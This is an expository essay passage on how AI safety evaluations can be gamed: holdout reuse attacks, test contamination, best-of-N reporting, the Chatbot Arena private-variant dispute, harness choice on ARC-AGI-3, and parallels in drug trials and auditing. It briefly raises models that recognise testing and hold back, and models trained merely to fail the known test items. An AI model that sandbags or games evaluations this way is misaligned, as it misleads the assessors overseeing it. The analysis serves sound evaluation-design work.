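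Defenders of error rates can accept that the reason for stopping is irrelevant if the tester uses e-values and reports everything. The guarantee e-values provide also fails when runs go unreported. Suppose the developer deletes the record after every failure and starts again with the evidence at 1. A model that fails 5% of the time will then produce its 73 clean trials in a row after about 830 trials on average, and the published record will show no failures. To start a new run honestly, the developer has to carry the old evidence forward by multiplying it by the new. If the first run ended at 0.2, the second must reach 100 by itself before the total reaches 20.

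### Sequential tests of AI systems

AI evaluators have adopted these methods mainly to save money, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Several use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s. It multiplies likelihood ratios as in the worked example but adds a lower limit at which the tester gives up. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether an update has made an agent worse. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, a fixed-size test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test with the same error limits needs an average of about 54 by Wald's approximation.

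Wald's test and e-values are closely related. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a betting-based certificate for systems of several agents and shows that it becomes Wald's test when the tester makes the best possible bet. The certificate doesn't assume that failures are independent, which is useful because, in the paper's experiment, two copies of the same model working in sequence both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

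Zhou, Vossler and colleagues considered auditors who choose each new case in light of earlier results, as people do when looking for weaknesses. Their method can declare that a system has a weak spot as soon as the evidence reaches 20, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. They also proved that an auditor cannot declare a pass early in the same way. Until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, no valid test can do better than chance at detecting that the search will fail, because the next case might still expose a weakness. Even after the budget is used up, a pass only shows that this auditor didn't find a weakness. In their simulations, less capable auditors often passed systems that had a serious weak spot.

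Developers must also decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting method to put an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this probability was below 10%. The method counts a trivial bug and a catastrophe equally, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot deal with very rare failures that would do enormous harm.

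The UK AI Security Institute has taken a Bayesian approach. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the institute's optstop software, which stops collecting data when the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch cites the principle that stopping rules don't affect Bayesian conclusions. In nine trial settings, the software would have cut between 57% and 97% of the planned trials while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping for precision is less dangerous than stopping for a favourable score, but the two can coincide. Estimates become precise quickly when a model almost never succeeds, which is the reassuring result in a test for dangerous abilities. Pilditch therefore made the software treat its uncertainty as five times larger when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

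In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited sample sizes and stresses that optstop guarantees the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true value. That guarantee may be acceptable for comparing models, but it is a weak basis for clearing a model whose score is close to a danger threshold.

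Evaluators can also use sequential evidence after a system has passed. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the evaluator registers a reference failure rate and a false-alarm level α before deployment, then after every use updates the evidence that the system fails more often than that rate. If the evidence reaches 1/α, the evaluator revokes the approval. A system whose failure probability stays at or below the registered rate has at most an α probability of losing its approval during the monitoring period, so the evaluator can justify reopening a pass as well as a fail.

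## How reusing a test makes it less informative

Sequential tests rely on every trial being a fresh draw. A developer breaks that assumption if it adjusts its model after seeing a score and then retests it on the same items. The next score partly measures how well the developer has adapted to those items, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting. This can happen even if the developer never sees the correct answers.

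Suppose an assessor holds the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and tells the developer only the total score of each submission. The developer submits a set of answers and scores 50. It then changes its answer to question 1 and submits again. If the score rises to 51, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 49, the old one was. The developer can learn every answer within 101 submissions by repeating this for each question.

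### Gaining accuracy from random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, describe a less obvious attack that works even on questions the attacker has never read:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score 50% or better.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept sets.
4. Submit those majority answers.

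On a test with 4,000 questions, a random set of answers usually scores within about a point of 50%, and the kept sets average about 50.6%. Each kept set is therefore right slightly more often than it is wrong, and a majority vote amplifies this advantage. After 500 random submissions, the majority answers would score about 58%, while the best single submission would score about 52.4%.

The attacker has learned nothing that applies to other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. As the number of submissions grew, the majority answers kept improving on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attack works even if the organiser rounds each score to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

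When a developer uses earlier scores to choose later models, the false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. If the developer had chosen all k models before seeing any scores, the largest error would grow only as √(log k/n), as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions increases the false gain tenfold in the first case, but raises the largest error by only about 40% in the second. Mania and colleagues calculate that a test of 50,000 images could score more than 257,000 models chosen in advance, all to within one percentage point, with 95% probability.

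Small tests become uninformative after far fewer submissions. On 100 yes-or-no questions, 100 random submissions are enough to reach about 70%. Real developers don't submit random answers, but they try many small changes, keep those that improve the score and combine them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working this way on pure noise. The analyst picked out features that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no model could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

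### Ways to limit the leak

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which gives the analyst as little information as possible. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each submitted model as follows:

1. It compares the model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
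3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single item has much influence on the replies. The number of models the holdout set can check then grows exponentially with its size, provided few of them overfit. The reported scores, however, become less precise. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but with a threshold of four percentage points its scores could be wrong by about that much. An error of that size could change the developer's result of 53 solved hacking tasks from a fail to a pass.

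Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If a team's best score is 70% and the margin is one point, submissions that actually score 70.6% and 40% both get the reply "70%". Random submissions rarely set new records, so the majority-vote attack gets few useful replies. The rule does little harm to honest teams. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the top ten hardly changed.

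An assessor who used the Ladder for a safety test would still need to record every score privately, because the Ladder hides failed attempts that follow a good one. Participants can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

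Limits on the number of submissions have the same weakness, as the organisers of the ImageNet challenge discovered in 2015. They let each team submit results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to their test server twice a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. Baidu had announced a record result, but its lead was narrow. According to BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*, the error rates of Google and Microsoft were 4.94% and 4.8%.

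The organisers said that the extra submissions could have helped the team pick the best of many similar models and decide which methods to develop next. They declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. The ban makes sense because a team keeps what it learned from a score even after the score is struck out, and the organisers were also concerned about new models that built on the old results. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that he had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

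### Why reuse often does less harm than expected

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage researchers had done by reusing ImageNet's images for almost a decade. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website and paying workers to select them. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

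Adaptive overfitting, the obvious explanation, didn't fit the results. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old and new test sets, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, or 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If the models had overfitted this way, the newest ones should have gained the least on the new images, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old ones.

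Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder. When they chose the photographs that workers had most often matched to each category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided unequal difficulty by studying 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Although some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions, any overfitting typically raised the leaders' public scores by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, or public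 and private parts that differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set and questioned whether limits on reuse make results more reliable.

More recent evidence is similar. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that repeatedly score different training settings on the same validation data and found no harm from the reuse in about 60% of them.

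Researchers have offered several explanations, which may all be partly right. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule. Mania and colleagues found that developers' models are very similar. On average, two models from a set of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing many such models is therefore less likely to produce a high score by luck than the number of models suggests. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) showed that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two options, but rules out just one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

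These findings are reassuring about large benchmarks (standard tests that many developers share), but a safety test may have only 100 tasks and a pass-or-fail result. Kaggle's contestants also knew that a private test set would decide the winner, so they had little to gain from overfitting to the public one. A developer retaking the same safety test doesn't have that reason to avoid overfitting.

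### When the test gets into the training data

The image studies also assumed that the answers stayed hidden. But a language model's training data can contain the answers, which is called contamination. OpenAI feared this had happened with ExploitBench. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copied test files, blog posts that discuss the answers and deliberate inclusion. Removing exact copies can still leave paraphrases and translations.

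Contamination can have a large effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data lowered a model's error below what the researchers' formula predicted for unlimited training on clean data. The models were small, and further training on fresh text reduced the effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to the data for the last stage of a model's training. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data. A version trained on about a hundred times as much data, 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

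*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied four recent base models (models before their final training as assistants) by giving them a test question and letting them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA. This shows that the tests were in the training data, though not that anyone put them there on purpose.

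When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are rough, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items anyway and may have memorised others that it never wrote out.

The researchers also tested finished models on altered versions of 89 familiar coding tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered ones. As with the new ImageNet photographs, some of that drop may be only because the altered tasks were harder. A music task provides stronger evidence. The model had to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and the instructions gave no vocal ranges. But when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four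 ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

A developer may not notice contamination in its own model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training measurements look the same whether a model has improved or has absorbed the test. To tell the difference, the developer needs an outside check, such as withheld variants of the test or items written after it finished collecting the training data.

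### Telling a repair from training against the test

A developer that fails a safety test faces the same ambiguity. Suppose the developer whose model solved 53 of the 100 hacking tasks retrains it, and the new version solves only 30 of them. The model may have become worse at hacking in general, or it may merely have learned to fail or refuse those tasks. A score on the old tasks cannot distinguish the two, but 100 new ones can. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

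| Version of the model | Old tasks solved | New tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 53 | 48 |
| Retrained against the test | 30 | 46 |
| Retrained, with the ability really reduced | 30 | 27 |

The assessor also has to run the original model on the new test, because Recht and colleagues' experience suggests that the new tasks will be somewhat harder or easier than the old ones, however carefully the assessor matches them. Suppose the original model scored 53 on the old test and would score 48 on the new one, while the retrained model scores 46 on the new one. If the assessor tested only the retrained model, the developer could present the fall from 53 to 46 as a partial repair, although the two models differ by only 2 points on the same tasks. With 100 tasks, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so this comparison would detect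 a large repair but could easily miss a small one.

The new tasks must also differ in more than wording, because training on a task can improve results on paraphrases of it. New hacking tasks, for example, should involve different software and different flaws but require the same skills. Even good new tasks will give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

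In *AI Evaluation Authorities* (2024), Chadda, McGregor and colleagues argue that assessors should never show safety test items to the companies they test, and should report only general findings. If a company learns that its model does badly on names from certain languages, but not which names were in the test, it has to fix the general problem. The paper also cites a standard AI textbook, which tells readers to get a completely new test set if they dislike a result and want to try again.

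Secrecy makes repairs harder, as Chadda and colleagues acknowledge, because it can hide exactly how a model fails. After a fail, the assessor could instead release the used tasks for the developer to study and exclude them from all later scores. This requires a supply of unused tasks. Recht and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement, in which the makers of a test collect more items than they need, split them at random and keep one part hidden for years. They knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. An assessor who commissioned 300 hacking tasks at the start could divide them at random into three sets of 100, use one and keep the others hidden. The sets would differ in difficulty only by chance, and the developer would know before the first test that it could be re-evaluated at most twice.

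## Running many evaluations and publishing the best

A reserve of unused tasks limits what a developer can learn from a test. But even a developer who learns nothing from it can mislead readers by running many evaluations and publishing only the best result. Repeated attempts can inflate a published score, just as they can turn a fail into a pass.

Suppose a developer wants to advertise how well its model programs. The model would solve 50% of all such tasks, and each score on 100 tasks has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 5 points. A single score is right on average, because the error is as likely to be positive as negative. The highest of several scores is too high on average, because the developer keeps the luckiest error and discards the rest. If N is the number of independent scores, T the true score and σ the standard error, then:

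Expected highest score = T + m_N × σ

Here m_N is the average highest value among N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column of the table covers a developer that reruns the same 100 tasks, so scores differ only by chance between runs, with a standard error of 2.5 points. It assumes that those tasks are of average difficulty for the model.

| Scores obtained (N) | m_N | Expected best, new tasks each time | Expected best, same tasks each time |
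| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 56.3 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few extra scores. Going from one score to ten adds 7.7 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 4.8 more, so capping hidden runs at ten would help little. A larger test would help more, because quadrupling the number of tasks halves both the standard error and the inflation.

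In a test for dangerous abilities, the best result is the lowest score. The developer whose model solved 53 of 100 hacking tasks could rerun those tasks ten times. If 53 was the model's real average on them, the developer could expect the lowest of the ten scores to be about 49, just under the threshold of 50.

### A better model or a luckier score

Developers usually compare several variants of a model that differ in their final training or instructions. One variant may score highest because it is better, because it was lucky, or both.

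Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, σ the standard error of each measurement, and m_N the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If the true scores and measurement errors are normally distributed, the best of N scores will exceed the variants' average by an expected m_N × √(τ² + σ²). On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that gain is real. With 20 variants and τ and σ both equal to 5 points, the top score will be about 13 points above average, and the winner's true score will be about 6.6 points above average. If the variants barely differ, with τ equal to 1, the top score will still be about 9.5 points above average, but the winner's true score will be only about 0.4 points above average.

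To separate luck from real advantage, the developer can test the winner again on fresh tasks, since only any real advantage will carry over to the second score. Picking the best of 20 variants is therefore good engineering, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to pick it.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed with the operators of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, about how much of such a gain was luck. Users of the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

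*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many private variants and published only the scores they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

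Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage and found that testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from only 10 variants. They also tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

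Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. It dismissed the simulated gain, saying the researchers had picked the spread of the scores arbitrarily. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and this bias would shrink towards zero as users cast fresh votes. It also argued that a leaderboard should help companies find their best model.

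Arena is right about the noise. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the objection still stands, because a company that can discard one of two noisy scores will publish the higher one. On average, that score is about 6 points too high, and in this case it was enough to pass four competitors.

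Arena's argument about the size of the effect is also stronger. If opponents are evenly matched and their scores are already known, a score from n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. For 27 identical models, the inflation would be about 13 points after 3,000 votes and 22 after 1,000. The simulated gain of 50 points requires a wider spread of scores, and real differences between variants could account for some of that spread.

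How much bias remains depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If it scored the winner only on fresh votes, the selection bias would be gone. If it pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, three fifths of the bias would remain, or about 7 of the 11 points. Either way, the correction comes after the launch, when a company has already had the publicity from its first score.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena pointed out that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could use them. It counted nine private tests for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised that a future policy would say explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Even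 a reader who knew the rule could not have told from the leaderboard that a score was the best of 27.

Private tests can give a company useful data as well as extra chances at a high score. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but companies that learn users' tastes from extra tests may still produce variants that are better at winning votes than at anything else.

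### Scores that a provider can withdraw

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to forbid providers from retracting any. They also proposed a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per provider.

Arena accepted part of this. Under its April 2026 policy, nobody can pause or end the test of a publicly available model once it begins, and Arena will release the score when the test is complete. For an unreleased model, the provider gets the result privately, may withdraw the model at any time, and may test several variants. If the provider later releases one of them, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. A provider that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

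A public test on Arena is therefore close to binding, but providers can also test privately without the public learning how many variants they tried. This is a reasonable compromise for a leaderboard whose users want to know which available model is best. New votes will eventually correct a lucky score, and a rejected variant that nobody can use does little harm.

For a safety test, the withdrawn results matter more. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 variants, finds that 19 help users plan an attack, and releases the twentieth. A fresh test could confirm that the released variant is safer. But the 19 failures show that the developer's training methods usually produce a dangerous model, and users might be able to restore the dangerous behavior with a little retraining. Permanent records of private tests would preserve that information, even if only the assessor could see them. They might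 also discourage developers from testing early versions, so an assessor would need to give developers a reason to test early.

### Choosing the setup after seeing the score

A developer can also pick the most flattering test setup, which can change a score far more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

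The dispute over these setups began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test through its own interface, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and argued that every benchmark measures both a model and the software around it. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup, without special settings for any provider, to make comparisons fair.

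By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize was testing with both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran each setup at six levels of reasoning effort:

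| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%, the highest of the twelve results. Choosing the best effort level within the adapted setup added little, since the six results on that setup average 98.3%. The choice of setup mattered much more, as the best score on the standard setup was 37 points lower. Extra runs would not close that gap, because the two setups measure different things.

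Both scores are correct. ARC Prize says the standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. A customer who will use those features may care more about the adapted score, but should not compare it with another model's standard score. ARC Prize published both figures on the day of the launch, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, and promised to keep labelling them separately. News reports do not always make this distinction. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the newer model's 100% without the 70.3%.

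In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may be tempted to publish its lowest score instead of its highest, because a lower score looks safer. But if it ran hacking tasks with both kinds of setup, the higher score would be the relevant one, provided that attackers could get a similar setup, since they will use whatever works best. Publishing every setup with its score would let readers judge for themselves which score is relevant.

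### Counting successful drug trials

Medicine has a longer record of selective reporting, and drug regulators can measure it because companies must send them the results of all their later-stage trials to get a drug approved. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The critical review *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and that all but one of these appeared in journals. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* counts 23 unpublished trials in total, so 22 of the 36 less favourable trials were unpublished.

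The omissions made the drugs look more effective. Across all the trials in the FDA's files, the average benefit over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations of the patients' depression scores. In the journals it was 0.41, about a third higher.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. That was 47% of negative trials, up from 11% in the earlier comparison, and the inflation of the average benefit had halved to 0.05. Six negative trials were never published. The company behind desvenlafaxine published the other two together, using a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result looked positive.

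The clearest case is vilazodone, whose maker published two positive trials and left five negative ones unpublished. A doctor who read the journals would have seen only the successes. The FDA approved the drug even though it had seen the results of all seven trials.

That decision has plausible explanations. Some of the unpublished trials tested low doses that were not clearly among those the FDA approved. When Turner and colleagues counted only the clearly approved doses, the inflation for vilazodone fell to nearly zero. A trial can also fail because it was a poor test, for example if even an established drug does no better than a placebo in it. The failed trials should still remain in the record, since readers need them to judge such explanations.

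The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. A rule that counts successes can be strict or lenient, depending on how many trials the company runs. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant benefit in any one trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it will collect enough successes is then:

| Trials run | At least one success | At least two successes |
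| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 16.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 2.5% |

Two successes in two trials would be very strong evidence, but requiring two successes in ten trials is no more demanding than requiring one success in a single trial.

The FDA has moved away from expecting two trials, a change Prasad and Makary announced in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). They note that since 1997 the agency has had the legal power to approve a drug after a single well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence, which can come from laboratory work, animal studies, related drugs, patient records or a second trial. In June the agency issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft treats one trial plus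 confirmatory evidence as the default, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Companies will generally have to show either that the trial is highly persuasive or that the confirmatory evidence is strong.

One large, well-run trial can be better evidence than two small ones, and the confirmatory evidence adds protection that the table leaves out. But hidden failures do more harm under a one-success rule. With seven trials, the useless drug has a 16% chance of meeting that rule, compared with 1.2% if it needs two successes. The company can also choose which confirmatory evidence to present. The FDA can account for this only if it knows about every trial and weighs the failures too. An AI assessor who accepts one good result, together with supporting evidence that the developer selects,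 needs the same information about every evaluation.

### What readers can infer from silence

In theory, companies would disclose bad results even without a law if readers assumed the worst about any missing result. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both developed this argument in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has run one test, on which any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The developer can hide the score but cannot fake one.

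If no developer published its score, readers would assume an average of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing. Readers would infer that the rest had scored between 0 and 50 and lower their estimate to 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. The same logic applies when a developer runs several tests. If readers know that it ran ten and it publishes eight, they can assume that the other two went as badly as possible, so it might as well publish them.

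The argument breaks down when readers do not know whether a test took place, a situation Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some silent developers have no score to report, so readers cannot treat silence as proof of a terrible score. If readers in the same example think there is an even chance that the developer ran the test, the process stops at about 41. Developers with lower scores keep quiet, and readers estimate every silent developer's score at 41, which is too high for those that did badly and too low for many that never tested.

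*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) extends the analysis to a party that decides how much research to do. If others can see how much it does, the party discloses everything, for the reason Grossman and Milgrom gave. If they cannot, it hides unfavourable results, so readers discount what it publishes. Doing less research would not reduce this discount, so the party does more than it otherwise would. Henry calls this "the cost of proving your honesty". AI developers would have the same reason to run extra tests, so an honest developer could benefit from a rule that made the number of its tests visible, as trial registries are meant to do in medicine.

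Readers can still learn something when the number of tests is hidden, provided that testing is expensive, because favourable results cost less to collect when the claim is true. In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), Mike Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte modelled someone who can keep running tests in secret and show only the favourable ones. They found that this person can still persuade a sceptical decision-maker by presenting enough favourable results, if each test is accurate enough.

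For example, suppose each test costs $100,000 and the pass rates are 90% for a safe model and 10% for an unsafe one, as before. Getting eleven passes takes about 12 tests on average with a safe model, which cost about $1.2 million, and about 110 tests with an unsafe one, which cost $11 million. If approval is worth $10 million, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will not try, so eleven published passes are good evidence that the model is safe even though nobody knows how many tests failed.

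The required number of passes grows with the value of approval. Felgenhauer and Schulte showed that if the decision-maker can consider only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible once the stakes are too high. AI evaluations are especially exposed to this problem because a developer can often rerun one cheaply. At $1,000 per test, the decision-maker would have to require more than 1,000 published passes to deter the same developer. Even that many would not be enough if the chosen tasks happened to suit an unsafe model, because its developer could collect passes almost as cheaply as the developer of a safe one.

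## Replacing an assessor who gives an unwelcome answer

A developer that cannot get the result it wants from one assessor can hire another. Suppose an outside laboratory confirms that the developer's model solves 53 of the 100 hacking tasks. The developer ends the contract and hires a second laboratory, which gives the model fewer tools and less time and reports a score of 41. The developer publishes only the second report. This is called opinion shopping, and it can work even if both laboratories are honest.

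Changing assessors gives a developer more ways to get a favorable result than retesting with the same one, because laboratories' results differ by method as well as by chance. A developer that finds a lenient laboratory doesn't need a lucky run, and a retest there would not expose the error in the first result.

### How companies shop for an auditor

The practice is best known from financial auditing. A listed company publishes accounts, and an outside audit firm, which the company chooses and pays, gives an opinion on them. Opinion shopping typically goes like this:

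1. The auditor objects to the way the company has recorded a transaction, or warns that it will report a serious problem.
2. Managers describe the issue to other audit firms and find one that seems more accommodating.
3. The company dismisses the first auditor and engages the second.
4. Investors receive only the second auditor's opinion.

Sometimes the threat of dismissal is enough to make the first auditor give way. A company that already has a lenient auditor can also shop for a favorable opinion by keeping that auditor.

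Assessments often depend on judgement. For example, US auditors assess a company's internal controls, the checks that are meant to keep errors out of its accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an important error, the company has a "material weakness" and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion. A "significant deficiency" is less severe and does not require one. Newton, Persellin and colleagues point out in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016) that auditors can honestly disagree about which of the two they have found, and that a company can exploit this disagreement.

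### US rules on changing auditors

US companies may replace their auditors, but they must disclose the change publicly. When an auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, the company has four business days to report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a public notice of important events. According to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the company cannot wait for its annual report, even if that is due within days.

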